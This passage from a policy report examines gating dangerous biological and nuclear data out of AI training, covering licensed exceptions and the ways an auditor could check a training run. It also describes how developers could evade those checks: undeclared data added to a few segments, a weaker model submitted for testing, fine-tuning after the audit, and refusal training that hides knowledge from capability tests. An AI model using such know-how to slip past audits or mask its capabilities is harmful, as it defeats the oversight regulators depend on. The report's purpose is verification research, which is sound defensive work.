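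Thresholds of 10<sup>25</sup> or 10<sup>26</sup> operations spare smaller developers the cost of compliance, but the protein models that lost and regained their performance on viruses had at most 3 billion parameters. A gate for biology would therefore have to drop the computing threshold or set a much lower one for models trained on biological sequences. The burden would be light for sequence data, because each record is already labelled with its organism, but heavier for text. The *Deep Ignorance* word list is cheap to run, but a start-up could hardly afford $200,000 for its own expert documents and questions.

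Putting part of the duty on the organizations that supply the data would be more practical. Small developers mostly train on public datasets assembled by others, and even Reflection AI began with pages from commercial suppliers and Common Crawl. If a few large suppliers offered a version filtered to an official standard, a small company could comply by using it and keeping proof that it had. A determined company could still get the unfiltered version from a supplier abroad, but most developers are not trying to evade the rule and only lack an expert, such as a virologist, who could identify the dangerous data.

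### Licences for medicine and defence

Some of the people who would lose most from restricting this data are working to prevent the same harms the restriction targets. Vaccine designers need models with detailed information about viruses, and hospital security staff need models that can find security flaws before attackers do. The main response to this problem is a licensed exception, under which the public gets a model without the restricted knowledge and vetted users get a model with it.

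The June episode produced a rough version of this within two weeks. The second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), listed the approved organizations in an annex and also covered their foreign employees. Anthropic described the organizations as US bodies that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that OpenAI was also asked to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at first. Neither arrangement came with published rules on how an organization, such as a hospital, could get approved.

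The 2025 rule was more orderly. Its exception depended on where a company had its headquarters and on its security measures, and it exempted the foreign staff of American and allied companies from the start. The first Anthropic letter had no such exemption, and Rozenshtein points out that a control on employees could exclude the researchers needed to fix the problem. However, the location of a laboratory's headquarters is a poor test of whether it should have access for medical work. Brazil was not among the 18 partners, so a Brazilian laboratory fighting an outbreak would have needed a licence that BIS would refuse by default. A gate could instead license particular projects, as the secure research environments proposed for biological data would.

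A separate model for vetted users is also harder to provide when the restriction applies to training. Fable and Mythos could share one set of weights because only their safeguards differed. Under a gate, the public model must never have learned the material, so the developer needs a second model or a way to add the knowledge later. Training two models from scratch would double the largest cost. Fine-tuning a filtered model on the restricted data is far cheaper, at under $80 for the largest protein model in the October 2026 experiment. But an attacker would use the same process, so making a filtered model more resistant to retraining also makes it more expensive for the developer to produce a version for virologists.

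The removable block of weights that Roland and colleagues tested would avoid most of this cost, since the developer trains only once, but a plain ban on training with restricted data would forbid it. To allow this method, a statute with licensed exceptions would have to permit some of that training, probably on condition that the developer removes the block before any public release and can show that it did.

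The licence would need to cover the developer's security as well as the users' identities. BIS defended its presumption against exporting weights by pointing out that a single theft could give a terrorist group permanent access to everything a model can do. A virology model kept for vetted laboratories would be a more attractive target than the public one, and the developer could not at first distinguish an intruder using a stolen password from an approved user.

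## How an auditor could check what went into a training run

A developer that says it kept restricted documents out of a model is making three claims: that it ran an approved filter, that the resulting dataset is clean, and that it trained the model on that dataset and nothing else. A filter can run as described and still miss many restricted documents, and a developer can prepare a clean dataset and then train on a different one. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) listed the verification of training data as an unsolved problem. It remains unsolved for frontier models, although the methods have improved.

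### Whether the filter ran

An auditor would start with provenance records, which show where each batch of data came from, which filter version and threshold the developer used, and how much data the filter removed. China's standards already require some of this information. But the developer writes these records itself, so the auditor needs a way to match them to the actual files.

An auditor could use cryptographic fingerprints, or hashes, to check whether a developer changed its training data. A hash is a short string that a program calculates from a file. Changing a single letter of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash. For a large dataset, the developer hashes every document, then hashes the hashes in pairs, and repeats this until only one string remains, the root. If the developer publishes the root before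 training, then adding, dropping or swapping a document later would produce a root that doesn't match the published one. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) proposed a signed tree of hashes that covered the training procedure as well as the data.

The tree also lets a developer prove that one document is in the dataset without revealing the others. The developer hands over one hash for each level. A billion documents need about 30 levels, so the proof is roughly a kilobyte.

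An auditor who has fingerprints of the filter and of the data before and after filtering can draw random documents from the unfiltered data, run the filter on them, and check that the results match what the developer kept and removed. This takes little work and is fairly convincing, but it shows only that the filter ran, because a dataset full of restricted papers would also have a valid fingerprint.

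### What a clean sample proves

The obvious way to check the filtered dataset is to read some of it. Suppose that a share *p* of the documents is restricted and the auditor reads *n* of them at random. The chance of finding none is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. To get the largest share that is still reasonably compatible with finding nothing, set that chance to 5 per cent and solve for *p*:

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05

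n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. So an auditor who finds nothing in 4,000 documents can say, with 95 per cent confidence, that less than 0.075 per cent of the dataset is restricted. A dataset of a billion documents could still contain up to 750,000 restricted ones, which is more than the 100,000 in the invented dataset used earlier, before filtering.

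| Documents read, none restricted | Upper bound on restricted share | Restricted documents possible in a billion | Time for one reader at a minute each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.075% | 750,000 | 8 working days |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100,000 | 3 months |
| 600,000 | 0.0005% | 5,000 | 5 years |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1,000 | 25 years |

These figures apply to a reader who never misses a restricted document. A reader who catches nine in ten would have to read about 11 per cent more to get the same bound.

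China's manual check also uses 4,000 items, but it allows up to 160 bad ones. A dataset that only just passed could have a true rate of bad items of about 4.5 per cent, or 45 million documents in a billion. Weapons knowledge is much rarer than that. If 0.01 per cent of documents were restricted, or 100,000 in a billion, a perfect reader checking 4,000 random items from an unfiltered dataset would find none of them about 67 per cent of the time (0.9999<sup>4,000</sup> ≈ 0.67). If a good filter had cut the 100,000 restricted documents to 5,000, the reader would find none 98 per cent of the time. A clean result is therefore hardly any evidence that filtering took place.

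### Looking where restricted documents are likely to be

An auditor can check a dataset much more efficiently by running a classifier over all of it and reading only from the documents it flags. With random sampling, nearly all of the auditor's reading time would go to irrelevant text, such as recipes and football reports.

Suppose 5,000 restricted documents remain in a dataset of a billion, and the auditor's classifier flags ten million documents, including 4,000 of the restricted ones. Restricted documents then make up 0.04 per cent of the flagged documents, 80 times their share of the whole dataset. A random sample of 4,000 flagged documents will include at least one restricted document about 80 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for a sample of the same size from the whole dataset. Reading the documents the classifier scored highest should work better than sampling the flagged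 documents at random.

The search works only if the auditor's classifier makes different mistakes from the developer's. The auditor could use a classifier built from different examples and search terms chosen by a virologist, with another set of both for each major language. Even then, the auditor would learn little from the search about the thousand restricted documents outside the pile.

An auditor can also search for particular papers. Ordinary hashes work poorly for this because a web copy with a different page header has a different hash. The auditor would instead need fingerprints of short overlapping passages, which find partial copies but not translations or paraphrases.

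An auditor can also test the filter by adding known restricted papers to the raw data and counting how many get through. The auditor then has the developer delete those papers before training. If the filter catches all of 300 planted papers, its miss rate for similar papers is probably below about 1 per cent. It could still miss restricted material in forum posts.

### Proof of training data

None of this shows that the developer used the dataset it presented. Retraining the model from scratch would nearly settle the question, but Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud point out in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) that a government that did so routinely would have to spend as much on computing as all AI developers combined. They coined the term "proof-of-training-data" for the developer's problem of proving to an outsider which data produced a given set of weights. Shavit had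 sketched the wider framework in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), in which the auditor reruns only selected segments of training.

In Choi and colleagues' scheme, the developer gives the auditor a transcript of the training run, which the auditor can test in several ways. The transcript contains the data, code, settings and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training.

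- **Rerunning a segment.** The auditor starts from one checkpoint, trains on the data the developer says came next, and compares the result with the following checkpoint. The two never match exactly, because of small random differences in how chips calculate, so the auditor has to allow some tolerance.
- **Looking for fresh memories.** For a while, a model predicts text it has just trained on better than similar text it has not. If the developer invented a checkpoint, or skipped much of the data it declared, that temporary advantage is missing.
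- **Fixing the order of the data.** The developer has to calculate the random seed that sets the starting weights and the order of the documents from a hash of the dataset. Changing one character reshuffles everything, so the developer cannot train on one dataset and later construct an innocent one that fits the same checkpoints.

The fixed starting weights also prevent a developer from training on a private dataset first and on the approved one afterwards, a simpler trick that *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) describes.

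Choi and colleagues ran their main experiments on a model with 124 million parameters, trained on about 8.8 billion tokens. If an auditor applied their new tests to 1 per cent of the data, the tests would use about 1.3 per cent as much computation as the training did, plus the computation needed to rerun any segments.

The scheme is weakest at detecting undeclared additions, which are what a gate is meant to stop. The memorization test cannot find them because the auditor does not have the extra text to test. Rerunning finds them if the auditor picks the right segment. In one experiment, it exposed a segment to which the researchers had secretly added 5 per cent of computer code. But the researchers concede that a modest addition to a few segments would go undetected. Their scheme also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where the data does not exist until the model produces it.

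### Recording every step

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) address the choice of segments by recording the whole run. A program runs alongside training and, for every update, fingerprints the data batch and the weights before and after. It adds the fingerprints to a signed chain of records and checks a random 1 per cent of updates by rerunning them. Fingerprinting all the weights each time would be too slow, so the program uses a compressed projection of them. A false update must either show in the projection or alter a great many weights, and altering that many makes a rerun more likely to expose it.

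The system added at most 19 per cent to training time and 11 per cent to memory use on a model with 2.02 billion parameters. Liu and Sharma measured this on two processors over 100 million tokens, a tiny part of a normal training run. In their tests, the system almost always detected when someone had added, removed or substituted enough data to corrupt a model deliberately.

Reruns are less likely to catch smaller additions. If only reruns can expose a false update, and each update has a 1 per cent chance of being rerun, then *k* false updates all escape with probability 0.99<sup>k</sup>. That is 5 per cent for 300 updates, but 74 per cent for 30. Filtering helps here. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* substantially resisted 10,000 steps of hostile training, so a developer that wanted to put the knowledge back would perhaps need so many updates that it would get caught. It is risky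 to rely on this, however, because the protein models recovered for under $80.

A bigger problem for a regulator is that the fast version depends on a scrambled program that runs on the developer's own machine, and the developer is assumed to be unable to take it apart or imitate it. That assumption may be good enough for Liu and Sharma's public leaderboard of academic models, but it is a lot to assume about a company with excellent engineers and billions of dollars at stake.

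### Secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in a protected area that the machine's owner cannot read or alter, and then sign a report of what ran there. *PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) uses this feature on Intel and NVIDIA chips to certify each stage of a model's production. One report certifies that a named program turned one dataset into another, which is the evidence an auditor needs to check that a filter was run. Another links a finished model to the dataset and training instructions used to produce it.

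Large datasets sit on ordinary disks outside the protected area, where the owner could tamper with them, so the system fingerprints each record as the training program reads it. Because training programs read records in random order, the system combines the fingerprints by multiplication, which gives the same result in any order. The extra work is small compared with training but considerable for lighter jobs. For example, calculating simple statistics on one collection of books took 577 minutes instead of 332. The team fine-tuned models of up to 8 billion parameters, but the largest model it pretrained had 124 million.

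The protected mode slows training somewhat. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured a 13 per cent slowdown for a model of 41 billion parameters and 11 per cent for one of about 43 billion with a different design. With a lower-precision number format, the slowdown reached 24 per cent. Both work for a company in the confidential computing business, though their results do not especially favour it. They tested a single machine with eight processors, whereas frontier runs use thousands of machines. The protected mode blocks the usual fast route for data between machines, and Asad and Grunseid did not measure how much this slows training.

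Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude physical attacks from their threat model. That may be reasonable for a cloud customer, but in an audit the party under suspicion owns the building and can open the machines.

### Cryptographic proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the inputs. In principle this is ideal for an audit, because the auditor would not have to trust a chip maker or see any data. But the proofs take a long time to produce. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues needed 22 minutes to prove one training step of an image model with 10 million parameters. At that rate, proving the 18,000 steps in Choi and colleagues' experiment would take about nine months, and their model was 12 times larger.

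Fine-tuning is easier to prove when most of the weights stay fixed. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, report a system that proves one such step for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters in 122 to 249 seconds, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, estimate the overhead for full training at around 500,000 times. At that rate, Reflection AI's three-week run would take nearly 29,000 years to prove on the same hardware.

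| Method | Largest model trained | Cost | What the auditor has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript tests (Choi and colleagues) | 124 million | 1.3% of training computation, plus reruns | That no small additions escaped |
| Signed record of every update (Liu and Sharma) | 2.02 billion | Up to 19% more time | A scrambled program on the developer's machine |
| Certified training (Chantasantitam and colleagues) | 124 million pretrained, 8 billion fine-tuned | Under 11% for common operations, beyond the protected mode's own cost | The chip makers, and no physical tampering |
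| Proof of every step (Abbaszadeh and colleagues) | 10 million | 22 minutes per step | Cryptography |
| Proof of fine-tuning (reported by Xia and colleagues) | 13 billion | About 1,000 times the plain step | Cryptography |

Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang propose proving only randomly chosen pieces of the calculation, which would avoid most of the cost, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, a blueprint from June 2026. The developer would publish roots for its data and starting weights before training, and roots for the intermediate results during it. Devices on the network cables would separately record what passes between machines, so that the developer could not make up a run. The researchers estimate that this would add 2 to 10 per cent to the cost of training a model of 405 billion parameters, and that a working demonstration is about three years away.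 They also list thirteen unsolved problems, and nobody has run the system at scale.

The blueprint includes a check on the data's content, in which the developer proves that a public classifier flags less than an agreed share of the dataset. The proof uses a random sample and Hoeffding's inequality, a general-purpose statistical formula. This formula is a poor choice for rare content, because with no hits in 4,000 items it gives an upper bound of about 1.9 per cent, some 25 times looser than 3 ÷ n. Substituting a better formula would be easy. The need for a public classifier is a harder problem, because the criteria are secret, at least in nuclear matters.

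### Extra training after the audit

A developer could pass every check and then fine-tune the model on restricted papers, but this would change the weights and therefore their fingerprint. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can compare its fingerprint with the one in the audit record. A closed model stays on the company's servers, so the auditor would need proof of which weights produce its answers. The system from Chantasantitam and colleagues can provide this proof for individual answers.

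Other proposals are meant to detect undeclared training directly. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes tapping the network cables in a data centre and later rerunning random samples of the recorded work on isolated machines. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* proposes checking that a data centre's work has a property that ordinary use of a model naturally has and frontier training cannot have. Both are designed for large-scale work, and a few hours of fine-tuning on a handful of processors might well happen outside the monitored data centres.

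### Testing the finished model for a particular text

An auditor with no records can examine only the model. Membership inference tests whether a given text was in the training data, usually by checking whether the model assigns the text a higher probability than expected. It works fairly well on small models and on fine-tuning data, but mostly poorly on large pretraining sets. *Winter Soldier* (2025) describes the results on language models as close to random chance.

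A large model may train on a document only once among billions, which leaves a faint trace to detect. It is also not always clear what counts as being in the data. According to *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026), a text that was never in the dataset may overlap heavily with texts that were, while a paraphrase can carry the same information without matching any of them. Some early successes at detecting training data were also illusory. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) reports that researchers had used dates to separate texts inside the training data from texts outside it, so the two groups differed in more than whether the model had trained on them, and the scores were unreliable.

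Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025) report the most thorough test in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They applied one of the strongest known methods, which involves training many comparison models, to models of up to a billion parameters. The method detected training texts, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. AUC is the chance that the test ranks a random text from the training data above a random text from outside it, so guessing scores 0.5. An auditor could not accuse a developer on that basis. If a test wrongly flags 5 per cent of unseen texts, it would flag about 500 of 10,000 restricted papers even if the developer had trained on none of them.

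Testing a whole collection at once is more promising than testing documents one at a time, because weak evidence from many documents can add up to strong evidence. The owner of a controlled dataset might also insert distinctive nonsense text and later check whether a model can complete it. This could reveal a leak from a secure research environment, but it doesn't help with papers that are already published.

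### Capability tests as evidence

Testing what a model can do gives only weak evidence of what went into its training run, whether or not the test finds a dangerous capability. A regulator might still prefer such tests to examining the data, because they are much cheaper and capability is what people are worried about.

A model may do badly on questions about dangerous biology because it never saw the restricted papers or because it learned to refuse. Lee and colleagues' refusal-trained model scored 1.9 per cent on WMDP-Bio although the knowledge was still in its weights, but a score so far below random guessing is itself a sign of refusal. China's standard for generative AI services, in CSET's translation, requires at least 90 per cent of a model's sampled answers to be free of the listed risks, and a refusal presumably counts as free of them. An auditor can avoid the problem of refusals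 by measuring how well the model predicts virology text, but a poor result doesn't prove that the restricted text was left out of training. Glarou and Jaggi's suppression method trains a model on restricted text to make it predict that text badly.

An auditor can learn more about a model that fails dangerous-capability questions by fine-tuning it. If the model can answer after a few hundred steps, it had probably already learned the material and a safeguard was hiding it. If it still fails after thousands of steps, it probably never learned the material. This test is expensive, and there is no agreed threshold for how many steps separate the two cases.

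A high score doesn't prove a breach either. The model may have inferred the answers from textbooks or learned them from the few documents that any filter misses. Anthropic's model kept about two-thirds of the measured knowledge even though its training data was filtered. The researchers knew this because they could compare it with an otherwise identical unfiltered model, which an auditor normally won't have. A high score justifies inspecting the data, but a fine would need more evidence.

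A developer might submit a weaker model for such tests than the one it sells. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol to close this loophole. The developer first commits to a fingerprint of the model's weights, the auditor then chooses the test texts, and the developer proves the model's score on them without revealing the weights. Proving the main parts of this calculation took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters, regardless of how long the original training had lasted. The proof does not cover the training data, so the protocol would suit a law that banned the capability better than one that banned the documents.

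### How export and defence law check compliance

US export law generally requires exporters to keep records of their transactions for five years and produce them when officials ask. These records show what the company sent, to whom, and under which licence. A developer that trained on a controlled drawing in its own data centre might have no transaction to record.

Voluntary disclosure would transfer better. A company that discovers its own export violation can report it to the State or Commerce Department and expect a lighter penalty, and Commerce may treat a deliberate decision not to report a significant violation as an aggravating factor. Developers will find restricted documents after training, since every filter misses some and later tools will be better. A rule that encouraged them to report these documents would produce information that no random sample could. The rule would have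 to be lenient, because a developer that expected to lose the whole model would have a strong reason not to look. Export officials can also hear about a violation from a freight company, a bank or a foreign customer. Few outsiders would notice a violation involving training data, so protection for employees who report one matters more.

For years, defence contractors mostly vouched for their own computer security. In November 2025, the Defense Department began writing the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification programme into contracts. Under the programme, many contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified information must have an accredited outside firm assess them every three years against 110 security requirements. A senior company official must also affirm compliance every year. Government assessors carry out a further inspection for the most sensitive of this work.

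The assessors read documents, interview staff and test controls, but they do not search the company's files for leaked drawings. The equivalent for AI would be to inspect the filtering process, including its written criteria, filter versions, logs and staff training. This is quite feasible now and would provide evidence that the filter ran. It would be weaker evidence that the dataset was clean, and weaker still about undeclared data. The programme's other strength is that a contractor cannot win the contract without the required certificate. Most AI developers could manage without defence work, so a similar requirement for AI would need some other penalty. The contractor also chooses and pays its assessor, which gives the assessor an obvious incentive to be lenient.

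### Secrets on both sides

Choi and colleagues' scheme requires a developer to hand over the full recipe for its training dataset, which is among its most valuable secrets, along with its weights and code. They suggest running the checks on an isolated computer cluster that both sides trust. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a cryptographic alternative, ZkAudit, in which the developer commits to its data and weights, proves that the weights came from training on that data, and then answers an auditor's queries without showing the auditor the data.

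Copyright gives developers another reason to resist. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion over pirated books, and the next plaintiff would ask a court to order disclosure of any signed record of every training document. Publishing only the root reveals nothing about individual books, but a publisher could check for its own files if the developer published a hash for each document or let the public query whether a text was in the data. A legislature could forbid the use of audit records in copyright suits, but authors would have good reason to object to a safety law that kept this evidence out of court.

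The auditor is also a risk, because a targeted search collects the most dangerous documents in the dataset for someone to read. Published virology papers call for precautions, such as letting the auditor read them only on the developer's premises. Showing controlled technical data to a foreign auditor could itself be an export. For nuclear information, the auditor would need a security clearance and could not tell the developer which web pages had failed the check.

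In that last case, the developer wants to keep its data secret and the government wants to do the same with its criteria. An isolated room could work here too. The dataset and the government's classifier would go in, and only a count of restricted documents would come out. Officials would have to limit how many counts a developer could request, since the developer could use repeated counts to work out the criteria.
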